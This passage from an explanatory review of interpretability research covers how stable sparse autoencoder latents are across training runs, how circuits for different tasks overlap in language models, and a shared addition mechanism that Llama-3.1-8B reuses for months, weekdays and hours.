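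The features in the plane violate the distinctness condition of the uniqueness theorems, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Training then does little to favor the true features over other directions that cover the plane equally well, so the random starting weights influence which directions the SAE learns.

Even here, rotation within the plane can't fully explain the reappearance rate. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. If another run had 20 latents pointing in random directions within the plane, at least one would almost always be within that angle of a given latent, and the reappearance rate would be near 100%. A rate of 25% implies that few latents landed in the plane or that many pointed partly out of it.

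The individual features were still present in the data. The researchers selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent was active and added the SAE's reconstruction error to that latent's contribution. They then sorted the results into 20 clusters, whose centres were much closer to the true features than the original latents were. This works only because they knew how many features to look for, and putting the corrected directions back into the SAE didn't improve its reconstruction. Still, it shows that an unstable latent can be a poor version of a real feature.

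The synthetic model shows that a crowded subspace is enough to produce instability. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

In a crowded region, a stable latent might pass the cosine test only because an unrelated direction happens to be close. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when matched latents fire. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched latents and at most 0.03 for the second-closest latent. So these matches are real, at least in terms of which tokens the latents respond to. The researchers didn't test whether matched latents have the same effect on the model.

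### Whether the most heavily used latents recur

Parts on which many behaviours depend should be among the most active, so it matters whether the most active latents recur. Song and colleagues found that latents in their TopK SAE matched their partners more closely the more often they fired. The average cosine was 0.51 for latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens, 0.84 for those that fired between 54 and 1,200 times, and 0.96 for the 33 most active. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most active latents appeared in all nine SAEs, but a sizeable number of orphans fired more often than the average shared latent.

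Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which latents would be stable. They measured each predictor by how often it ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so 50% is chance. Firing frequency alone scored 61%. The best single predictor, at 82%, was crowding, meaning the average cosine between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Six such statistics together scored 87%. Crowded latents recurred more than isolated ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite because every run should be forced to find the isolated ones.

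Firing frequency probably appears to matter less here because Lim and colleagues excluded latents that fired fewer than about 76 times per million tokens. Latents that rare had the lowest agreement in Song and colleagues' data. They are the least likely to recur, but above that threshold, firing more often makes a latent only slightly more likely to recur.

A latent can also recur reliably without being a clean unit. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, ask what a dictionary needs if its latents are to serve as atomic interpretable units, the basic terms of an explanation. They derive five requirements:

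- no two latents duplicate each other;
- the dictionary covers all the relevant concepts;
- each latent stands for one concept;
- no latent is dead;
- only a few latents are active on each input.

Most evaluations check such requirements by averaging over all latents equally. Zhang and Wang argue that this hides the latents that matter most, and they measure a latent's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input:

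ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

A latent's dominance is its share of the total activation on an input, so three latents active with strengths 6, 3 and 1 have dominance 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Across hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input, and in some SAEs more than 30%. The dominant latents were systematically harder to interpret than the others and more likely to have near-duplicates.

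Heavily used latents tend to recur when the method is rerun with another seed, but they may represent mixtures of concepts, so their stability is only partial evidence that they are reusable features. Near-duplicate latents also inflate measured recurrence when the matching rule lets several latents match the same one in the other run.

Heavy use in this sense doesn't imply reuse either. A latent that fires on every comma is active in almost any text, whether or not the answers to arithmetic or date questions depend on it. Gerasimov and colleagues' removal test shows that stable latents, as a group, matter for predicting general text, but it doesn't show whether any one of them contributes to several behaviours.

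### Attempts at a cure

Song and colleagues want agreement between seeds to become a standard measure of SAE quality, reported separately for common and rare latents. They argue that stable dictionaries would save researchers from interpreting every new SAE from scratch, and that circuits built from latents are hard to verify if the latents change with each run. They respond to critics who think SAEs need only be useful by arguing that stable parts make a useful decomposition more useful.

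They also tested whether agreement between runs indicates that an SAE has found the true features. On artificial data with 16 true features and a TopK SAE of the right size, the average cosine similarity with the true features was 0.97, and agreement between runs was about as high. When the dictionary was too large, with 160 latents for 80 features, the average was 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 between runs, because different runs chose different latents from among several good matches for the same feature. An SAE can therefore recover the true features well despite a low agreement score, while in the example of the cubes and eggs, a wrong SAE had a perfect score.

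Another approach is to change the SAE. Working with image models, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, required every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or to stay close to one. In practice they used weighted averages of the centres of 32,000 clusters of activations. On DINOv2, the average cosine between matched latents from different runs was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for a TopK SAE and 0.71 for a ReLU SAE. The new SAE explained 89% of the variation, almost the same as TopK.

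Brzozowski and Chung object that every archetypal run starts from the same dictionary, with each decoder direction at one of these cluster centres. To test whether this explains the agreement, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting directions and trained it with no constraint. They used images of rabbits, following Fel and colleagues' public example, and text activations from Pythia-160M. Distance in the table is 1 minus the average cosine between matched latents, so a lower distance means more agreement.

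| SAE | Distance, images | Distance, text | Variation explained, images | Variation explained, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 57% | 94% |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.170 | 54% | 76% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 57% | 91% |

Runs of the ordinary SAE with a shared start matched each other more closely than runs of the archetypal SAE did, and they reconstructed the activations better. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs from different random starts on the text activations. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a latent to the nearest one in the other run had fallen from about 0.88 to 0.35. For ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to about 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence in this setting.

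This is good evidence that the shared start can produce the reported stability by itself. However, the experiments are small, with one class of images, one layer of one language model, and no search for better settings. They also don't address Fel and colleagues' other results. For instance, in collages of known objects, single latents of a relaxed archetypal SAE could detect individual objects with about 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK.

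Brzozowski and Chung had proposed their own remedy shortly before, in *Aligned Training*. An ordinary SAE learns each latent's encoder direction e and decoder direction d separately. Suppose a single latent reconstructs an activation x that points along d. The encoder computes the strength e · x, and the output is (e · x)d. This equals x only if e · d = 1. In trained SAEs, e · d is close to 1 for many latents but near zero for a substantial group.

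Aligned training imposes the condition on every latent. Instead of learning e directly, the SAE learns an unrestricted vector a and computes

e = a + [(1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²] d

Multiplying both sides by d gives e · d = a · d + 1 − a · d = 1 for any a. Fixing this product at 1 removes some of the freedom that lets runs differ, and it adds no settings to tune.

In ordinary SAEs, latents with a higher value of e · d also tended to have closer matches in another SAE, with a correlation of 0.65. On Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents, aligned TopK SAEs agreed more closely across seeds than standard ones throughout training. These runs started from different points, so the objection to archetypal SAEs doesn't apply to this gain in agreement. Aligned training also reduced dead latents to almost none (from about 20% in a small ReLU SAE) and generally improved reconstruction. Brzozowski and Chung tested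 only two language models and mostly trained on 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what Gerasimov and colleagues used.

Gerasimov and colleagues combined several runs without changing the training method. They pooled the latents from independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that had reappeared most often, and briefly trained the result as a new SAE. It explained about as much of the variation as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. Some of that stability comes from selecting latents that had recurred, and a few became less stable during the final training. On standard tests, the new SAE was slightly better at detecting concepts using a single latent (0.67 against 0.66) and slightly worse at removing an unwanted association from a classifier (0.26 against 0.27).

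## Circuits found for different tasks in one network

Researchers can compare the circuits for two tasks in one network by counting the attention heads, MLP blocks or neurons that appear in both. A large overlap may mean that the network solves both tasks in the same way. It may also occur because every task needs the shared units, or because the method tends to select them. Early studies mostly compared similar tasks, so they couldn't easily distinguish between these explanations.

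### Names and colours

One of the best-known circuits in a language model performs indirect-object identification, as in completing "After Anna and Paul left, Paul wrote to" with "Anna". Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit in GPT-2 Small in 2022. Some attention heads detect that "Paul" appears twice. Inhibition heads then steer later mover heads away from "Paul", so the mover heads attend mostly to "Anna" and copy it into the prediction.

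In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether a larger model, GPT-2 Medium, also uses the same circuit for a task about coloured objects. A prompt might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. The wording has little in common with the sentences about names, but in both tasks the model must choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

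The researchers traced both circuits by path patching, which changes only the signal that one head sends to chosen later units. The colour circuit also starts with heads that detect a repeated word, here "pencil", and ends with mostly the same mover heads. In the middle step, it uses "content gatherer" heads instead of inhibition heads. These bring information about the pencil to the end of the prompt and steer the mover heads towards its colour. When the researchers stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what the model would score by picking one of the three colours at random. Doing the same to random heads in those layers had no effect.

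Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) belonged to both circuits. Only the name circuit included three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of any word it attends to, while three content gatherer heads were unique to the colour circuit. Together, the two circuits contain just these 32 heads, so their Jaccard index (shared heads divided by all heads in either circuit) is 0.78. It would be 0.64 if 78% were the shared portion of each circuit. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about two of the network's 384 heads.

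GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only half the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

The rise in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had to know the right answer to direct the heads' attention to the wrong ones. Changing the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, but that head directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so changing it can raise accuracy without the rest of the circuit. Changing the inhibition heads alone is a better test, and it raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the answer, as expected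 from the name circuit.

The study compared only attention heads, so it can't show whether the two tasks share MLP blocks. It also didn't measure overlap with unrelated tasks, but Merullo and colleagues note that in GPT-2 Small, the circuit for choosing an end year later than a start year has essentially no heads in common with the name circuit.

### Sequences and string edits

In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) chose three tasks with an obvious common structure: continuing a sequence of numerals, number words or months. They removed attention heads and MLP blocks from GPT-2 Small one at a time, and put a component back if removing it made performance fall below 80% of its original level.

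The circuits for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months all contained attention heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 (the first number is the layer) and MLP block 9. Head 4.4 detects neighbouring members of a sequence, head 7.11 carries this information to the last token, and head 9.1 attends to the most recent member. The correct next member usually became the model's top prediction only after MLP block 9. Without head 4.4, performance fell by about a third on numerals and number words and by 73% on months.

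Lan and colleagues then tested arithmetic in Llama-2-7B. They removed the heads they had found for each kind of sequence and gave the model two-digit sums and subtractions. It failed on 92–100% of them, compared with 20–33% when random heads were removed. They concluded that sequences and arithmetic share circuits. However, the comparison covered only number sequences and arithmetic, so the same heads might be just as necessary for unrelated tasks, such as naming capital cities.

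In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) used string operations instead of natural language to gain more control. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations, such as copying a string, reversing it, or swapping its first and last symbols. They analyzed single coordinates of the vectors that attention and MLP blocks add to the residual stream, not neurons inside the MLP blocks. For each operation, they trained a mask to keep as few coordinates as possible while still reproducing the full model's output, with every other coordinate fixed at its average.

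Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.20–0.30. That may not be far above chance, because the circuits were large. The largest kept 39% of the coordinates, and two random circuits that each kept 30% would have an index of 0.18. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, at 0.36–0.42, yet they generally did worse than other circuits when tested on each other's tasks.

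The copying results fit the idea of a shared step better. The copy circuit was the smallest, and most of it lay inside the others. The circuits for swapping, repeating the whole string and echoing its last symbol could also copy strings, but the copy circuit couldn't do their tasks. We would expect this pattern if those operations used copying as a step.

The repeat and reverse circuits combined could echo the last symbol with 78% accuracy, though neither could do so on its own. Some of this gain could come from size alone, because combining circuits also restores more of the network. The combined circuits for swapping and reversing reached only 33% accuracy on shifting.

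### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani tested whether overlap disappears when the tasks have little in common. They used six:

- two-digit addition;
- Boolean logic, such as evaluating "true and (false or true)";
- indirect-object identification;
- multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage;
- easy science questions from a multiple-choice benchmark called ARC;
- harder science questions from the same benchmark.

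They studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. For every task and model, they built one circuit from attention heads and MLP blocks and another from MLP neurons, scoring the units with both EAP-IG and RelP. In the main results, an example's circuit is its top-scoring 10% of units, and a task's circuit is the set of units that appear in at least half of its examples' circuits.

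| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse across a task's examples | Average overlap between two tasks (Jaccard) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | about 0.38 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | at most 0.12 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | at most 0.12 | 26.8 points |

Most of the components in one example's circuit recurred in other examples of the same task, but they were barely specific to that task. Under EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did. Under RelP, the average gap was 5.4 points, almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. The gap was close to zero in the other three models.

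Neurons showed the opposite pattern. Removing a task's own neuron circuit hurt performance on that task much more than removing another task's circuit, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Li and Subramani found almost no neurons that appeared in at least 85% of a task's examples. They saw the same contrast between components and neurons when they set activations to their average values instead of zero.

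The circuits for two tasks can therefore share many components even when the tasks have no obvious algorithm in common. Li and Subramani argue that the three earlier studies did not establish whether shared components reflected a common algorithm or were simply needed for every task. Their own tests were limited to models with at most 4 billion parameters and to tasks that did not require long answers or several steps.

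### Components that every task uses

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six task circuits found with EAP-IG. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's MLP blocks, and three were attention heads. Li and Subramani suggest that these MLP blocks are general infrastructure that later computations could depend on in any task. The blocks may store knowledge, turn tokens into a more useful form or adjust information about position.

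The three heads also looked general-purpose. One, in layer 15, directed 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, particularly the digits in sums, the true and false values in logic problems, and the names in sentences about people. Another, in layer 9, divided its attention between the body and the beginning-of-text token, and attended to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. The third, in layer 4, directed 76% of its attention to the beginning-of-text token, which carries no information about the task. Merullo and colleagues mention that researchers sometimes take this pattern as a sign that a head is idle, so this head may appear in all six circuits without doing important work.

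Li and Subramani looked at these heads' attention on only 16 prompts per task and left the MLP blocks for later work. To test whether shared components matter, they separately removed the shared and exclusive parts of each pair of circuits, counting only components that appeared in every example of a task. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task usually hurt other tasks at least as much as it hurt that one.

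Removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Component circuits can therefore identify specialised parts of a network, at least for some tasks.

The removal test shows that several tasks need the same components, but not that the components do the same job in each. An MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons. Addition could depend on some of them and science questions on others, and both tasks would still fail without the block. "Infrastructure" could therefore mean one operation that every task needs or many separate operations in the same block. Knowing what the block does for one task would help explain another only in the first case.

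### What the scoring method contributes

Switching the scoring method from EAP-IG to RelP changed a circuit's components more than switching the task did. For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits from two different tasks.

Published circuits for different tasks are hard to compare because the circuit found can depend on the method. If one team studies addition with RelP, another studies science questions with EAP-IG, and their circuits barely overlap, the network may use different components for the two tasks, or the difference may come from the methods. If both teams use EAP-IG and find similar circuits, the similarity may come from the kinds of component that EAP-IG tends to select.

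EAP-IG strongly favored MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B. The model has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, and each example's circuit was limited to 24 components. MLP blocks made up 20 to 24 of these, depending on the task. If two circuits each contained 23 of the 26 blocks, chosen at random, their Jaccard index would be about 0.79. In the Gemma models, the index for circuits from different tasks ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and Boolean logic and indirect-object identification had identical circuits. Overlap this high is therefore not evidence that the tasks are related.

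The preference for MLP blocks isn't necessarily a mistake, because patching a block of thousands of neurons may change the answer more than patching one head. If so, a high score partly reflects the block's size, and two tasks can share their highest-scoring components just because the network has few large components.

It is hard to tell which method finds better circuits. EAP-IG's component circuits had an average necessity of 0.56 and RelP's only 0.11, which suggests that EAP-IG is better at finding components whose removal matters. But the figure of 0.56 may be too high. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's addition circuit consists of 24 MLP blocks, which leaves only two for the random control, so the control cannot exactly match the circuit.

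For circuits made of neurons, the choice of method mattered less relative to the task. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.16, slightly above the average for different tasks under either method. The methods agreed most on addition, with an index of 0.32–0.43. Apart from the two sets of science questions, no pair of different tasks had an index above 0.19. So the two methods found some of the same neurons for addition, and few of those neurons appeared in other tasks' circuits.

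### The size of the units

An attention head or MLP block may look general only because it is too large a unit of analysis. If a block represents many features in superposition, two tasks can use the same block but different features within it. Dividing the block into neurons should then separate the tasks, as it did in Li and Subramani's experiments.

Removing a circuit made of whole components also removes much more of the network than removing a circuit made of neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the 24 MLP blocks in the addition circuit contain 92% of the model's MLP neurons, while the average neuron circuit contains about 2,200, or 1%. A model without 92% of its MLP neurons will probably fail at almost any task, so removing either of two such circuits will do about the same damage. The specificity gap will then be near zero even if the tasks use different neurons within the blocks.

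Two further results suggest that the amount removed affects specificity. When Li and Subramani included the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10%, the specificity gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 under RelP. When they kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit became specific in most models. A fairer comparison of components and neurons would remove about the same share of the network for both.

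Neurons have the opposite problem, since few recur across examples. Li and Subramani tried a third kind of unit, SAE latents, on Gemma-2-2B, using the public Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents for each of the 26 layers. They ran the model with its activations rewritten as latents plus the SAE's reconstruction error, so that removing a latent left the error unchanged.

Latents behaved much like neurons. Average reuse across a task's examples was 17.3% for latents and 9.4% for neurons in the same model, while reuse for components was at least 91% on every task. The specificity gap, as a percentage of each task's original accuracy, was 28.3% for latents and 29.7% for neurons. Latent circuits needed about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits. Dictionaries four times as large did not change reuse on two of the three tasks tested and lowered it slightly on addition.

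Most of the difference in reuse came from addition, where reuse was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. The latents may capture steps in addition that the model spreads over changing sets of neurons. But sums also look alike, so some recurring latents may respond to their common format. The experiment covered one model, and at one layer the SAE left 53% of the variation unexplained.

In indirect-object identification, removing the 256 latents that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top-scoring latents for each individual example sharply lowered the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that pick out the name differ between examples. A circuit built only from recurring units can therefore leave out the units that solve the task.

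Circuits for different tasks can overlap very little when the units are small, as a comparison of truthfulness and reasoning shows. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trained one probe to tell true statements from false ones and another to tell questions that require several facts from questions that require only one. They then built attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B to trace how learned features contribute to a probe's score. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce the outputs of MLP blocks and lets one feature contribute to several layers.

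Palit and colleagues found that the average Jaccard index between the truthfulness and reasoning graphs stayed below 0.07, whichever layers they compared. By the final layers, about 460 features appeared only in the reasoning graph, about 250 only in the truthfulness graph, and fewer than about 40 in both. The researchers had considered truthfulness and reasoning the most closely related of their four concepts, and they concluded that even closely related concepts use largely separate circuits.

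That conclusion may be too strong, because graphs for different prompts about the same concept also had little in common. But the features that best predicted each probe's score did recur, appearing 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Two graphs can share a small core of features even when most of their features differ, and a Jaccard index over all the features will barely reflect that core. Because the graphs explain probe scores rather than the model's answers, they also don't show whether the model uses the same features to judge a statement and to work through a question.

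### Signs of a shared algorithm

For unrelated tasks, general infrastructure, large units and biases in the scoring method can account for most of the overlap between component circuits. These factors explain less of the overlap between the name and colour circuits. Merullo and colleagues compared only heads, so large MLP blocks could not have inflated their figure, and the lack of overlap with the circuit for years suggests that their method doesn't select the same heads for every task. They also found that changing the inhibition heads affected the mover heads as expected from the name circuit. This is better evidence of a shared algorithm than the 78% overlap, though it comes from one pair of tasks in one small model.

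Researchers can also test for reuse by keeping the selected units fixed and changing the task. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) did this with Pythia-410M in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave the model long strings of symbols, such as 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and looked for attention heads that made its preference between "yes" and "no" depend on the counts.

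They then tested the eight selected heads on a task written in ordinary English. The model read 16 short reports about which of two states something was in, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and had to answer whether more reports supported one state than the other. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. Removing eight random heads, with as many from each layer as in the selected set, lowered it by 0.8 points.

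The eight heads therefore affect both tasks, but they may not weigh evidence in either. Both tasks ask for "yes" or "no", so the heads might only influence the choice between those two words. In further tests, the researchers selected eight heads using one order of the symbols and patched them in another, then scored how closely this reproduced the effect of changing the counts. A score of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no better than leaving the heads alone. The scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, so heads that accounted for the effect in one order sometimes failed to do so in another.

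## A shared addition mechanism found from several tasks

Separate searches for how Llama-3.1-8B computes months, weekdays, hours and plain sums led to the same small group of neurons. Feucht and colleagues wanted to know whether the model calculates dates by moving around its circular representations of months and weekdays. They asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?", with offsets of up to two full cycles, and also gave it sums of two numbers up to 100.

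The model's mistakes already suggested that it wasn't moving around a circle. It correctly answered every month question where the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% of those where the count ran past December. On a circle, the step from December to January should be no harder than the step from March to April.

### Four searches that led to one layer

Feucht and colleagues ran a separate distributed alignment search for each task. At each layer, they looked for a few directions at the last token that carried the starting point, the offset or the answer. The table shows the best interchange intervention accuracy (the share of swaps with the predicted effect) around the MLP block in layer 18.

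| Task | Start, before the block | Offset, before the block | Answer, after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often just after the block than just before it. Swapping the answer began to work at the same point, so the block apparently combines the two inputs. The search on plain sums separated the two numbers less cleanly, but it found their total in the same place.

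A shared layer is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because computations often happen at similar depths. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on months, weekdays and clock times. All three models switched from processing the question to forming the answer roughly two thirds of the way through, even though their accuracy on months ranged from 70% to 95%.

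Feucht and colleagues therefore compared the directions themselves. Around layers 16 to 20, the answer subspaces for different tasks overlapped much more than random subspaces do. They could also recover a circle of months at the month's own token across the layers. But a circle for the answer didn't appear reliably at the last token until layers 22–25, after the layer 18 block had combined the inputs.

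### From six months after August to February

According to Feucht and colleagues, the offset, 6, reaches the last token around layer 15, and the starting month, August, reaches it by layer 18. The MLP block in layer 18 then adds 6 to August's number, 8, to get 14. Later layers convert 14 to February, the second month of the next year, but the researchers did not study how.

To test this account, the researchers took the activations after the block on month questions and patched them into prompts such as "23 + 45 =", changing only the answer subspaces of the two tasks. In over 60% of cases, the model gave either the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. The extra 100 may appear because date questions involve small sums, which don't require the model to represent the hundreds digit.

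Questions whose sums are 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but patching from them produced different numbers, so the model was tracking more than a position in the twelve-month cycle.

The patch also produced the correct sum for 63% of the month questions that the model answered wrongly. For example, the model fails to name the month twenty months after October, which is June, but patching its activations into a plain sum can still produce 30, the correct total for 20 + 10. In these cases the model adds correctly but fails to convert the sum to a month, which fits the errors on counts that run past December.

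The researchers then patched in the other direction. For example, activations from "6 + 8 =" should change the answer to any month question to February. These patches produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on each of the three cyclic tasks, compared with 4–14% for guessing. On months, they worked about as often as the unpatched model correctly answered questions with the same sums.

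### Numbers as positions on several circles

The model does use circles at layer 18, but they are circles for numbers. For a period T, it represents a number n by the pair

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

which returns to its starting point every T numbers. Researchers call these Fourier features. A period of 2 separates odd from even, and a period of 10 tracks the last digit. The number 14 shares its position on the circle of 5 with 4, 9 and 19, and its position on the circle of 10 with 4 and 24. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 together still can't distinguish 14 from 4, or February from April, so the model also needs a longer period or some other measure of size.

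Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes for these pairs on plain sums, trying every period up to 150. The probes worked best at periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit a base-10 number system rather than cycles of 7, 12 or 24. The researchers then applied the same probes, without retraining them, to months, weekdays and hours, and again found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

The researchers also used the probes to change answers. "Four months after March" has the sum 7, so setting the model's position on each circle to that of 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average this worked across all the tasks, but they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and results for single prompts varied. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". The patches are stronger evidence than the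 steering because they used activations the model had produced itself.

Weekdays fit the account only after an adjustment. With Monday counted as 1, patching weekday questions into plain sums gave numbers that were consistently 4 too high, so the researchers renumbered Monday as 5. For steering, they counted Saturday as 0 because that gave the most consistent results. The two numberings may agree, because if Monday is 5 then Saturday is 10, and 10 is equivalent to 0 for the only periods used in weekday steering (2, 5 and 10). But the researchers chose both numberings to fit the results, and they don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

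### Twenty-eight neurons

To find the neurons that do the adding, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output lies in a task's answer subspace:

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

Here d is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires, and the columns of R are the directions that the search found for that task. The score is 1 if the whole vector lies in the subspace and 0 if none of it does. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye. At that threshold, 28 neurons qualified for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. Every neuron on the three shorter lists was also on the addition list, except for one on the hours list.

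The layer has about 14,000 neurons, so random lists of 16 and 28 would rarely share any. The Jaccard index with the addition list is 0.57 for months, 0.54 for weekdays and 0.86 for hours. These figures understate the agreement, because the neurons missing from the month and weekday lists have long periods, which matter only for larger numbers. However, the neuron lists aren't independent of the earlier result, because if the subspaces for two tasks overlap, the neurons that write to them will tend to overlap too.

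The next table shows the ablation results as accuracy on offsets within one cycle and on sums of numbers up to 100. For the third column, the researchers zeroed every neuron in the layer's MLP block except the 28, and for the fourth they zeroed only the 28.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 left | The 28 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
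| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons, 0.2% of the block, therefore account for most of its contribution to answering these questions. Reversing the sign of their activations reduced accuracy on addition even further, to 3%. When only the 28 remained, most of the new errors involved large numbers, so the list probably omits some neurons with long periods.

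The results were less clear for other wordings. When the question was about the time of a flight, the model's accuracy fell from 39% to 23% without the 28 neurons and to 20% with only those neurons left, so the rest of the block mattered about as much as they did. The ablations also covered only sums and questions about dates and times, so they can't show whether the neurons are specific to addition.

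The neurons fall into groups by period. Each neuron fires at regular intervals as the sum increases and writes to the circle with the same period. Feucht and colleagues recovered the same groups by clustering the neurons' output directions, without using their firing patterns. Different groups write in perpendicular directions, so they don't interfere with one another.

Llama's MLP blocks help explain how one neuron can respond to a combination of two numbers. Each neuron's activation is the product of two factors, both calculated from the incoming vector. In the hours task, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the offset. In one neuron with a period of 5, the first factor is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. The neuron therefore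 responds to "six hours after 15:00", whose sum is 21.

Different neurons compute different parts of the sum. Six neurons have a period of 5, and each adds a vector to the same plane. Together, these vectors point to the sum's position on the circle. Two other neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers removed only those two, probability shifted from the right month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

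### Number features in other models

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, also reuses parts of its addition mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces the model's calculations with attribution graphs built from cross-layer transcoder features. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another finds the last digit with a feature that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Together the paths give 95.

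The same feature fires on texts that don't look like arithmetic, such as tables of astronomical measurements and lists of costs. One example is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. The text contains neither 1959 nor a plus sign. In the attribution graph, five features also seen in plain sums combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

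When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the feature, the predicted year changed. Replacing it with a feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This swap is much better evidence of reuse than the feature firing on citations.

It is less clear how often the model reuses the feature this way. The researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present the successes. The feature also comes from one trained transcoder, so a second training run might divide the same computation differently.

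An earlier example of reuse involves single attention heads. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models that turn an item into the next one in its sequence, such as 1 into 2, Monday into Tuesday or January into February. An SAE trained on the inputs to one of these heads in Pythia-1.4B contained features for the last digit of a number. The feature for 2 was present for "2", "32", "February" and "second".

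A linear probe trained only on numerals found directions similar to the SAE's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71. It also identified the right digit for 94 of 102 items from other sequences, including number words, months, days and letters. When the researchers edited the head's input for "fifth" by subtracting the feature for 5 and adding the one for 7, the head produced "eighth". When the new digit was higher than the old one, such edits worked 89% of the time for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% of the time for months. They failed on days and letters, so numbers and months again gave clearer results than weekdays.

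The same head also completes acronyms, so finding it in two studies would not show that both tasks involve counting.

### Circuits with few neurons in common

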